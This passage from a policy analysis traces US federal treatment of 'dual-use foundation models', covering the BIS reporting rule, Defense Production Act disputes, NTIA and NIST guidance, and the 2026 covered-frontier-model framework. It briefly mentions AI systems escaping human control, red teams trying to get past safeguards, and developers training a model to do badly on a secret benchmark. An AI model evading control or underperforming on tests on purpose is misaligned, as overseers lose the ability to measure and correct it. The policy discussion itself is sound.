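BIS was also inconsistent about which weapons-related model tests it wanted to see, which would have left companies somewhat unsure what to prepare. Its explanation of the rule repeated the order's interim wording about biological weapons and "non-state actors", even though NIST's deadline for replacing that wording had passed in July. The press release instead mentioned tests of whether models lower barriers for "non-experts" to develop any of the four CBRN types. BIS used neither version in the proposed regulation's list of questions, which covered the results of "relevant" red-teaming, so it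 could have asked about chemical or nuclear tests.

### The number of companies and the penalties

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them technology companies with ample resources. The bureau acknowledged that the general threshold for models was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use", so there was a realistic possibility that no company had a model above the thresholds. It expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, but said it could update the thresholds to limit that growth.

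BIS estimated the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This is little time for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, although the estimate excludes the cost of running the safety tests.

The proposal contained no penalties, so enforcement would have depended on the Defense Production Act. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information under the act is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That sum would be negligible for a leading developer, so the fear of bad publicity or of losing government contracts would probably have done more to make companies comply.

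### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Critics of the reporting duty mostly attacked its legal basis. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to give federal contracts priority, lets the government pay for new production capacity, and lets the president collect information. The reporting duty used only the last of these powers. The president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is necessary or appropriate for administering the act, which expressly includes information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.

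BIS justified the proposed rule by pointing to the military's need for AI. Makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already use AI models, and more capable ones could improve their products. BIS argued that the government therefore needs to know how many companies are building such models, in case it has to encourage more production. It also needs to know whether the models are reliable, because a malfunction in a weapon could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

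To justify collecting the results of weapons-related tests, BIS also argued that the government must prepare the defense industry for the possibility that foreign adversaries or non-state actors will use AI to develop weapons. It said red-team results would help the government decide whether to invest in countermeasures or in better protection against theft.

Members of Congress and outside groups objected before BIS had proposed the rule. At a House hearing, one member complained that Congress had not authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" The member also said developers had to notify the government if they were "even considering" a new AI system, a description that left out the computing-power threshold.

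Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that campaigns for smaller government, opposed the duty. In *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023), it called the use of the act "unprecedented" and argued that AI was "a reality, not an emergency". On 26 January 2024, the day BIS issued the survey, it sued for records about the decision (*AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach*, 2024). That October, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) urged BIS in a public comment to withdraw the proposed rule, warning that it could stifle innovation and threaten companies' confidential information.

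The act's power to collect information does not depend on an emergency, so the argument that AI is not one is weak. Even the stronger power to reorder contracts does not currently require a declared emergency, which is why, according to the Congressional Research Service, a bill now before Congress would add that requirement.

The concern about confidential information is more reasonable. The act makes the answers confidential, but a government file on the security arrangements of every leading AI company would be an obvious target for spies. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

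The question about defense production is the hardest to answer. The statute mentions "reports" and "the keeping of such records", which suggests that Congress had more than one-time surveys in mind, so the quarterly schedule was probably not a problem in itself. The subject of the reports was more unusual. BIS's ordinary surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and production, and some include a few non-standard questions. Questions about computing clusters, planned models and security are fairly close to these topics, more so than a test of whether a chatbot helps people make a pathogen. The claim that the results of such a test would guide investment in the defense industry seems strained.

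BIS could have argued more directly that the rule served national defense, since the act's definition includes homeland security and keeping biological weapons away from terrorists clearly falls under that. But BIS would still have had to show that the information served the administration of the Defense Production Act, and officials' remarks would have made this harder. Raimondo had spoken of obtaining safety data "so we can review it", and Buchanan of a bar that companies had to meet. A company challenging the rule could have quoted both as evidence that the government wanted to supervise AI safety and that the industrial study was a pretext.

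On balance, the government has a good case under the text of the act for asking about training, clusters and security, and an arguable case for asking about weapons tests. No court is known to have decided the question, and the foundation's lawsuit could not have, because it concerned only access to records.

Some groups wanted the rule to go further. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a confidential channel through which employees of AI companies could report national security risks, and a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Without such a channel, BIS would have depended on each company's own account of its tests, which was a weakness of the rule. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* suggested that BIS interview employees and require companies to forecast when they or others would develop models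 with dangerous capabilities. It also proposed that companies fill in a summary form that non-experts could understand.

Forecasts would help the government plan, which is close to the purpose of an industrial survey. Interviews about employees' safety concerns would have looked more like supervision and given critics of the legal basis another argument.

### After January 2025

BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect. BIS is not known to have issued a final version since, and it is unclear whether it formally withdrew the proposal. The revocation also ended the instruction to collect reports on an ongoing basis, and BIS is not known to have repeated the 2024 survey of AI developers.

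The government's power to send such a survey did not come from Biden's order. BIS also relied on the Defense Production Act and on Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order that passed the president's information power to the Commerce Department. BIS could therefore require information from AI companies again without reviving the term "dual-use foundation model". The bureau still surveys other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America listed a planned Defense Production Act survey by BIS and the Department of War, covering about 500 manufacturers and the obstacles to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

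The Trump administration has so far chosen a voluntary arrangement for AI. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) includes a request to BIS, dated 7 August, for the text of a framework for disclosure and review before release. An official had described the framework as complete.

The Defense Production Act is in force as of early December 2026, but most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and if Biden's order had still existed then, its reporting duty would probably have had no statutory basis. Congress then extended the act to January 2026 and again to 30 September. A stopgap spending bill in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September moves the date to 11 December, and the president signed the bill on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The information power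 is not among the permanent provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), so it will also expire on 11 December if Congress does nothing.

Another extension seems likely, since Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the act to September 2031, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House bill would raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000 and bar the president from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal data. Neither change would prevent a future president from requiring reports on AI models, and the higher fine would still be small for the companies affected.

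## How federal agencies used the term in guidance and reports

The computing-power threshold applied only to reporting. Biden also ordered studies and guidance on dual-use foundation models, and the agencies that wrote them had no numerical threshold to use in place of the definition in section 3(k). They had to decide which models the term covered and how much the danger mattered. Their documents imposed no duties on AI companies.

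### NTIA's report on open-weight models

Section 4.6 of the order required the Commerce Department to consult the public about dual-use foundation models whose weights anyone can download, and then to advise the president on them. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 comments and published its report on 30 July 2024.

NTIA based the report on marginal risk, the approach that Stanford HAI had urged in its comments. It counted a risk only if it met three conditions:

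- Open models pose more of the risk than closed ones.
- Dual-use foundation models pose more of it than older technology, such as search engines, or AI models outside the definition.
- Future open models would add to the risk from those that people can already download.

For example, an open model with 70 billion parameters might be able to explain a difficult step in making a nerve agent. That risk fails NTIA's first condition if closed chatbots explain the step just as readily, the second if a search engine or an eight-billion-parameter model does, and the third if an older open model already does. NTIA included the third condition because nobody can recall weights after release, so a restriction works best on unreleased models. It considered this condition the most relevant to proposals for restricting weights.

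NTIA read the definition as excluding models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so under the second condition those models became part of the baseline. A dangerous small model would therefore make a large one look less risky by comparison. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, but nothing in its test enforces this.

NTIA also changed the order's weapons clause when it described the danger. It dropped "substantially" before "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" and added "produce" to the list of verbs. "Produce" covers building a nuclear bomb, which the order's verbs left out.

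NTIA concluded that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift for weapons compared with information on the internet. That was firmer than the evidence allowed. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 had been too small to rule out a modest effect, and NTIA itself wrote on the same page that it was unclear how the weapons information from open models compared with what people could get from closed models and search engines.

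If NTIA was right, no model available in July 2024 met the weapons clause, at least if the baseline is what people could already do with the internet. Models could still have met the definition through their hacking capabilities, but NTIA called the added cyber risk from open models uncertain too. Its report still used "dual-use foundation model" freely for models already on the market, so in practice the term there means little more than a large general model.

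### The advice to monitor

NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions on weights were justified or that they never would be. In its fact sheet, which had a more favorable tone, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as supporting wide availability of the key components of powerful models.

The report's main advice was to watch for danger and prepare to act. NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed that the government keep a list of specific risks. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each sign and decide in advance how they might respond if a model crossed it. Possible responses ranged from controls on physical materials to licensing before release or a ban on publishing the weights. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

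Closed models would provide much of the warning, because open models tend to gain the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it. The idea is sensible but works only if the delay is longer than officials need to act. NTIA expected open models to catch up within "months or years", while a federal regulation can take years. NTIA also warned that evidence that justified restricting a model might appear only after its release unless research and monitoring improved.

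NTIA's advice was reasonable given the evidence in mid-2024, when controlled trials had found no clear uplift and a ban would have ended much outside research on open models. It was much less useful for deciding when the government should change course, because NTIA put off setting the thresholds.

### Models that met only part of the definition

NTIA listed the definition's exclusion of capable small models as a limitation of its report and gave it as one reason for recommending continued monitoring. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released less than six months after Biden signed the order, has too few parameters to meet the size condition, but it outperformed the older Llama 2 70B, which is large enough, on several benchmarks.

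Another difficulty was biological design tools, which are specialized models that help scientists understand or design things such as proteins and DNA sequences. NTIA thought one of them, Evo, seemed to fit most of the definition, but noted that some others had only hundreds of millions of parameters. It decided to include sufficiently capable tools "of any scale" in the discussion because they could create new information, whereas language models mostly pass on what is already available.

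NTIA suggested ten factors for officials to consider in future monitoring. They included parameter count, training compute, the quality and secrecy of the training data, the number of people using a model, its measured abilities, and the kinds of data it can process, such as images or genetic sequences. NTIA gave no weights for combining the factors and said their importance would depend on the situation. Such a list would suit an official deciding which models to study, but a company could not use it to work out whether a law applied to it.

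The report had no legal force, so Trump's revocation of the order did not change its legal status. NTIA still had its glossary, including the full definition, online in June 2026.

### NIST's drafts on misuse

Biden told NIST to write guidelines to help developers, "especially of dual-use foundation models", red-team their systems. The work went to the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit within NIST. The institute published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024, the month of the order's deadline, and a second on 15 January 2025, five days before the order was revoked. Both drafts are voluntary and cover only deliberate misuse.

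The institute copied the whole definition into both drafts but treated its list of dangers as open-ended. It included sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent, which are not among the examples in section 3(k). It also seems to have read the order's third example differently from NTIA, which took the example to mean AI systems escaping human control. The first draft lists "aid deception and obfuscation" among the ways people could misuse a model, but the equivalent list in the second draft omits this.

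The first draft also uses "foundation model" in two senses. In the introduction, it is short for "dual-use foundation model", but the glossary defines it by training, size and range of uses, without requiring any dangerous ability. The institute fixed this in the second draft by giving both terms the full definition "for the purposes of these guidelines only".

For a developer worried about weapons, the second draft sets out roughly this process:

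1. Before training, estimate what the model will be able to do by comparing it with similar models already in use.
2. Describe who might misuse it, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, and which of those tasks the model could help with.
3. Estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm, compared with what the same people could do with existing models and other tools.
4. Plan safeguards and, if necessary, protect the weights from theft.
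5. Test the model's abilities, and have a red team try to get past its safeguards.
6. Release the model in a way that suits the remaining risk, preferably with a margin for error.
7. Watch for misuse afterward, and publish information about the tests and safeguards.

The first step partly addresses the complaint that a developer cannot know before training whether its model will meet the definition. An estimate is enough to plan safeguards, but it would be a weak basis for a legal duty. The third step includes existing AI models in the baseline, so a second dangerous model would seem to add little risk.

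The drafts differ most on who decides how much risk is too much. In the first, the institute asked each developer to define a risk threshold for every threat it had identified, considering how much the model cut the cost of an attack and how many more people could carry one out. These are sensible ways to measure how much a model lowers the barriers to an attack, but each company would choose its own limit. In the second draft, the institute dropped the request for thresholds and referred more loosely to an organization's "risk tolerances". It also softened its advice for cases where a developer cannot manage the risk, keeping the options of modifying or delaying a release but no longer mentioning canceling it.

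### The appendix on chemical and biological weapons

The second draft adds an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, which comes closest to an official explanation of the weapons clause. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes three kinds of non-state attacker: an organized violent group with some money, an individual with a PhD or similar experience in a relevant field, and a lone actor or small group with "limited expertise and resources". Only the last is clearly a non-expert. The appendix suggests assessing each by scientific training and laboratory experience, available time, access to materials, and skill at using AI models.

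It also divides the barrier into three parts. Technical barriers include the practical know-how needed to make a particular agent. Operational barriers include money, equipment and suppliers' checks on their customers. Motivational barriers include the belief that the project is too hard, which a model could weaken by making a complex process look manageable. The order's wording does not suggest motivational barriers, and a test of knowledge would not detect changes in them. The institute suggested that uplift studies also record changes in participants' confidence and motivation.

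The institute told developers to consider the whole chain of tasks, and noted that the harm may be limited if someone overcomes the technical barriers but not the operational ones. This is a better way to estimate risk, but it departs from the weapons clause, which read literally requires help with only a single step.

The appendix gives detailed advice on uplift trials. Participants should match the attacker the developer has in mind, and researchers should test participants' skills rather than rely on self-reports. Laboratory trials should last long enough for several attempts. Researchers may also need to look closely at the few best performers, since one very capable person could be a serious danger even if the average gain is small. The institute advised caution when test results conflict.

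The institute suggested matching access to the task rather than having models refuse all such questions. A user who wants help combining published research might need only an identity check and monitoring, while laboratory assistance could also require proof of a link to an institution. Help with spreading an agent or evading the screening of DNA orders would be highly restricted.

Neither draft has a similar appendix for radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, after the order was revoked, but is not known to have issued a final version (NIST, 2025). Companies may therefore never have received the finished testing guidance meant to replace the order's interim wording on biological weapons.

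### The secure-development profile

NIST did finish a third document, the AI supplement to its existing framework for writing secure software that section 4.1 of the order called for. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024), published in July 2024, adopts the term "as defined in EO 14110" but gives advice only on cybersecurity. For example, it recommends that secure storage for code also hold model weights.

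The definition makes almost no difference to this guidance. Booth and colleagues wrote for producers and buyers of generative AI as well as of dual-use foundation models, so readers can follow the advice without first establishing whether a model could help make a weapon. They were concerned more with attacks on the model, such as tampering with its weights, than with attacks the model might assist.

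NIST still listed the profile as a final publication in May 2026. It had issued the profile under a 2014 statute on federal information security, so the legal basis did not depend on the order. The profile is one of the few finished federal guidance documents that still use the term "dual-use foundation model", though removing the term would change little in the guidance.

### Homeland Security and the Energy Department

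The two departments with the most direct responsibility for weapons did not have to use the term for this work. Section 4.4 asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess how people could misuse AI to develop CBRN weapons and to describe the types of model that might present such risks. Those types could include small biological tools that section 3(k) would exclude. In its 2024 report, the department warned that lower barriers to entry could help attackers at every level of sophistication, so it was concerned about more than the non-experts in the weapons clause. It also warned that AI could make gaps in existing biological and chemical security rules more dangerous.

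Section 4.1(b) of the order gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools for evaluating AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to detect outputs that might represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to assess abilities that models were likely to gain soon. The passage covers AI models generally, with no minimum size. According to NTIA, the department also planned to use its supercomputers to study dual-use foundation models under an initiative called FASST.

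The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, so it had the classified knowledge that private testers lack. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the department's National Nuclear Security Administration had built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. The classifier was 96% accurate in early tests. It can help block misuse, but it does not measure how far a model lowers the barrier to a nuclear weapon.

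### The budget office and the October 2024 memorandum

In its March 2024 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, the White House budget office encouraged agencies to put risk-management terms into contracts for generative AI, particularly for dual-use foundation models. Because the advice covered all generative AI, an agency buying a chatbot had little need to check whether it met the definition's weapons clause, which would have been hard to do. A longer memorandum on purchasing that autumn focused on uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced both memorandums in April 2025.

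In his national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, Biden told the AI Safety Institute to issue guidance on risks "arising from dual-use foundation models", a passage that the institute quotes in its second draft. But he also asked the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two "frontier AI models" before their release. The memorandum defined these as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance, judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments. This definition has no parameter floor and does not require a dangerous ability. It is much easier to apply, but a model can stop meeting it when better ones appear, without becoming any less dangerous.

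### Did anyone define "substantially" or "non-expert"?

No federal agency is known to have defined either word, but the documents that covered weapons misuse in the most detail specified a baseline and a group of people to consider.

| Document | Baseline for added risk | People considered |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA, July 2024 | Closed models, small models, older technology and existing open models | "Non-experts", undefined |
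| U.S. AI Safety Institute, July 2024 | Other models and digital tools | Attackers chosen by the developer |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute, January 2025 | Existing models and other digital tools | Three kinds of non-state attacker, one with "limited expertise" |

The institute's profiles make "non-expert" a little clearer. Someone with a relevant PhD is evidently an expert, and the test is skill in the field that the attack requires, not general education. A biology undergraduate or an engineer with no laboratory experience could still count as either an expert or a non-expert.

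"Substantially" remained undefined, which is a practical problem. The institute advised researchers to make uplift studies large enough "to rule out concerning effect sizes", but did not specify what size is concerning. If 5% of beginners can complete a task without AI, then by the standard approximation a trial needs about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, and about 430 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 10%. A developer following the guidance would have had to decide what "substantially" meant before recruiting anyone.

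## The revocation of January 2025 and what replaced it in the executive branch

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, five days after the AI Safety Institute published its second draft. The AI order is listed between an order on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank (Federal Register, 2025). Trump later said, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, that he had revoked 78 Biden orders and memorandums. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, in which he told officials what to do with the work agencies had done under the AI order.

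### What the revocation ended and what it left

The revocation immediately ended Biden's instructions to agencies. The definition in section 3(k) applied only within the order, so it lost its legal function the same day, as did the computing-power threshold. The U.S. Code used to include Biden's order as a note to *Definitions*, a section of a statute on AI. One sentence in that section now records that the order existed and that Trump revoked it.

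A president cannot repeal a statute by revoking an executive order, so the Defense Production Act remained in force. Revocation also does not undo work that agencies have finished. The government could keep the reports that companies had filed in 2024, and published guidance stayed published. A final regulation stays in force until the agency repeals it, usually after another round of public comment. If BIS had finished its reporting rule before the revocation, companies would have had to keep reporting until the agency changed the rule or exempted them.

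In Executive Order 14148, Trump told two White House policy directors to review everything done under the 78 canceled documents and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". He also told the National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memorandums, including the October 2024 memorandum on AI.

The second order (Federal Register, 2025) required three White House advisers to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Biden's AI order. They had to identify any that might obstruct a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they had done so.

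Executive Order 14179 allowed some of the work done under Executive Order 14110 to continue. The new policy included national security, so an official could argue that work on AI and weapons served it. But Trump did not replace the definition of "dual-use foundation model" in section 3(k) of the old order. The only term he defined in the new one was "artificial intelligence", for which he used the definition in an existing statute.

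### The stated reasons

In the first order, Trump described the canceled measures collectively as "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical", citing diversity programs, border policy and climate policy as examples. In the second, he wrote that certain AI policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform on much the same grounds. Trump did not mention dual-use foundation models, the reporting duties or weapons in either order.

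These reasons are a weak case against the reporting duties, which were light and fell on few companies. The complaint about ideological bias has nothing to do with section 3(k), although it may apply to other parts of the order, such as those on civil rights. Trump did not use the better argument, made by critics who doubted that the Defense Production Act allowed questions about weapons tests.

The main harm from the revocation was lost information, since the reporting duty ended a month before Grok 3 became the first released model known to cross the threshold. In 2026, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico, in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, that officials had been dismissive of the risks and so had done "no preparatory work" and hired no experts. Khan is not a neutral source, and he overstated the point, because one part of the government had continued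 testing models.

### The weapons concern in 2025

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but the department still told the center to evaluate AI systems for national security risks. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list explicitly includes two of the four weapon types in section 3(k).

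CAISI cannot require a company to hand over a model. It inherited the institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer. Many other leading labs have since made their models available too, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that prefers this arrangement to new regulation.

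The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, as Executive Order 14179 required. Most of the plan is about building data centers, removing regulations and exporting American technology, but it also describes the most powerful AI systems as a possible source of new national security risks "in the near future", including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan covers all four types of weapon in Biden's definition and adds explosives. It recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have the relevant expertise.

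A separate part of the plan, on biology, warns that AI could give malicious actors new ways to synthesize dangerous pathogens. It recommends requiring federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. In 2023, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani had favored controls on materials.

The concern behind the weapons clause thus remained after the change of president, but it was no longer used to define a legal category. The Action Plan has no equivalent of "substantially" and doesn't need one, because it only calls for officials to investigate a risk, and companies did not have to work out whether their models fell within the plan.

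### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

Trump created a new category on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a note from the law firm Lewis Brisbois, attributes the change of approach to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The second example of a dangerous task in Biden's definition was almost the same ability.

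The order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with roughly these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
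2. The director of the NSA decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
3. A developer that wants to know whether a model it is building qualifies asks the government.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
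5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

The wording leaves some doubt about how far the NSA director's power extends. After mentioning the "threshold" for designating a model, the order assigns "such a determination" to the director. On a narrow reading, the director can only set the threshold. Lewis Brisbois and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both take the power to include the decision on each model. They are probably right, since the order names nobody else to make that decision. The order entitles the other officials to be consulted but gives them no veto.

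Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the review window runs before a model's release to trusted partners, not before its public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, two months before the public. The banks and utilities would have October to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

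According to Lewis Brisbois, the administration had earlier considered a 90-day window. Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, questioned whether 30 days was enough. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection of reactions by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues (2026), he noted that Washington had taken roughly two months to coordinate its response to Claude Mythos. The extra time before public release helps with that coordination, but only if the developer chooses to allow enough of it.

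### Whether CBRN capability counts

Executive Order 14409 does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the benchmark in section 3 measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking would therefore not be a covered frontier model under the order's text, though it could have been a dual-use foundation model under Biden's definition.

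The practical gap may be smaller for general models, because developers tend to improve many abilities at once, and a model good enough at hacking to qualify may well be strong in biology and chemistry too. The government could then get early access to it because of its hacking skill, but the order does not direct reviewers to test its other abilities during those 30 days. Specialized models lack this overlap. A protein model like ESM3 cannot attack a computer network, so a cyber benchmark would never identify it, even if it could contribute to a biological weapon.

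Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council praised the order partly because advanced models might help "nonstate actors to develop weapons of mass destruction". That risk is a reason to have some federal test, but the order does not establish one for those weapons, and testing for them seems to remain with CAISI. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser, warned that taking cyber evaluation away from CAISI could leave companies unsure which agency to deal with on which subject.

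### The framework that officials did not publish

The government completed the framework on time but had not published it, or any definition of a covered frontier model, by early December 2026. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks and a lawsuit.

White House officials discussed the framework with technology executives on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026) then reported its scope in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. His sources said it applied only to closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking abilities, as judged by benchmarks. They expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but possibly not Meta or SpaceX. They also thought companies and the White House might interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

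If that account is right, the test is at least partly relative, so a dangerous model can stop meeting it when better models appear. The "frontier AI model" definition in Biden's October 2024 memorandum has the same weakness.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open-weight models, which departs further from the 2023 approach. Biden's phrase "could be easily modified" made open models easier to include. The exemption has an economic rationale, since the administration wants American companies to compete with cheap open models from China. It is hard to defend on security grounds, because nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

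The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* that the government had not disclosed the framework's contents, legal basis or participating companies. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

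Officials then refused to release the main documents. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of them. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies, mostly emails, that identify the partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite the government's agreement in September to a process for answering the request.

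The first message about partners in the index is dated 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework. The government was therefore already helping to decide who could use new models while it was still writing the rules.

### The export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. The models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The concern was again cyber capabilities, not CBRN weapons.

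It is unclear which legal provision the department relied on. Export controls on commercial technology rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. That might explain why a ban on foreign users also cut Americans off from the models, since a company cannot easily check every user's nationality. But it is debatable whether Anthropic exports anything by answering a foreigner's questions, because the model weights stay on computers it controls.

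Trump's order did not rule out the ban. Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, but this limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not have made the framework mandatory anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. Export controls are authorized by statute, so Commerce could use them against one company while the framework stayed voluntary.

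Officials treated OpenAI less formally. Later in June, they pressed the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of administration-approved partners, according to PYMNTS.

### The 2023 and 2026 approaches compared

Biden and Trump both wanted officials to learn about the most advanced models early, but their orders differ on most other points. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) nevertheless dismissed the new framework as "more or less the exact same plan" that Biden had produced in 2023.

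| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Public definition and public computing-power threshold | Classified benchmark and unpublished threshold |
| Duty or invitation | Duty to report plans, security and test results | Invitation to give the government early access |
| Risks named | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyber capabilities only |
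| Who decides | The company, by comparing its training compute with a number | The director of the NSA |

Keeping the contents of a hacking test secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and some tasks might reveal flaws in real systems. It is less clear why the government must also hide a general description of the threshold and the seven pages of rules. Under Executive Order 14110, a company could estimate before training whether it would pass 10^26 operations, whereas under the 2026 order it has to ask the government and cannot check the answer. PBS reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes AI regulation, welcomed the voluntary process but worried about how vague the criteria were.

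The second row of the table understates the pressure on companies. In 2023 they had to report but could then release whatever they liked. In 2026 they have no duty to take part, yet the government has taken one company's models off the market and slowed another's release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework "voluntary" in name only. When Trump signed the order, a writer on the political right predicted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that it would lead to involuntary preapproval. The White House said in a statement quoted by PBS that it is "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

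The critics are right about the incentives. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, which is easy to believe after the events of June. But "licensing system" overstates the law, because a company that ignored the framework would not break any of its rules. To act against such a company, the government would have to use another power, such as export controls, and might have to defend that choice in court.

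A category based on cyber tests is much easier to apply than section 3(k) was. Testers can measure hacking directly by letting a model attack a simulated network and seeing whether it gets in, while evidence on the weapons clause has always been indirect. But the narrower list of risks means that the government's only current category of dangerous models leaves out weapons, the risk that Biden's order listed first.

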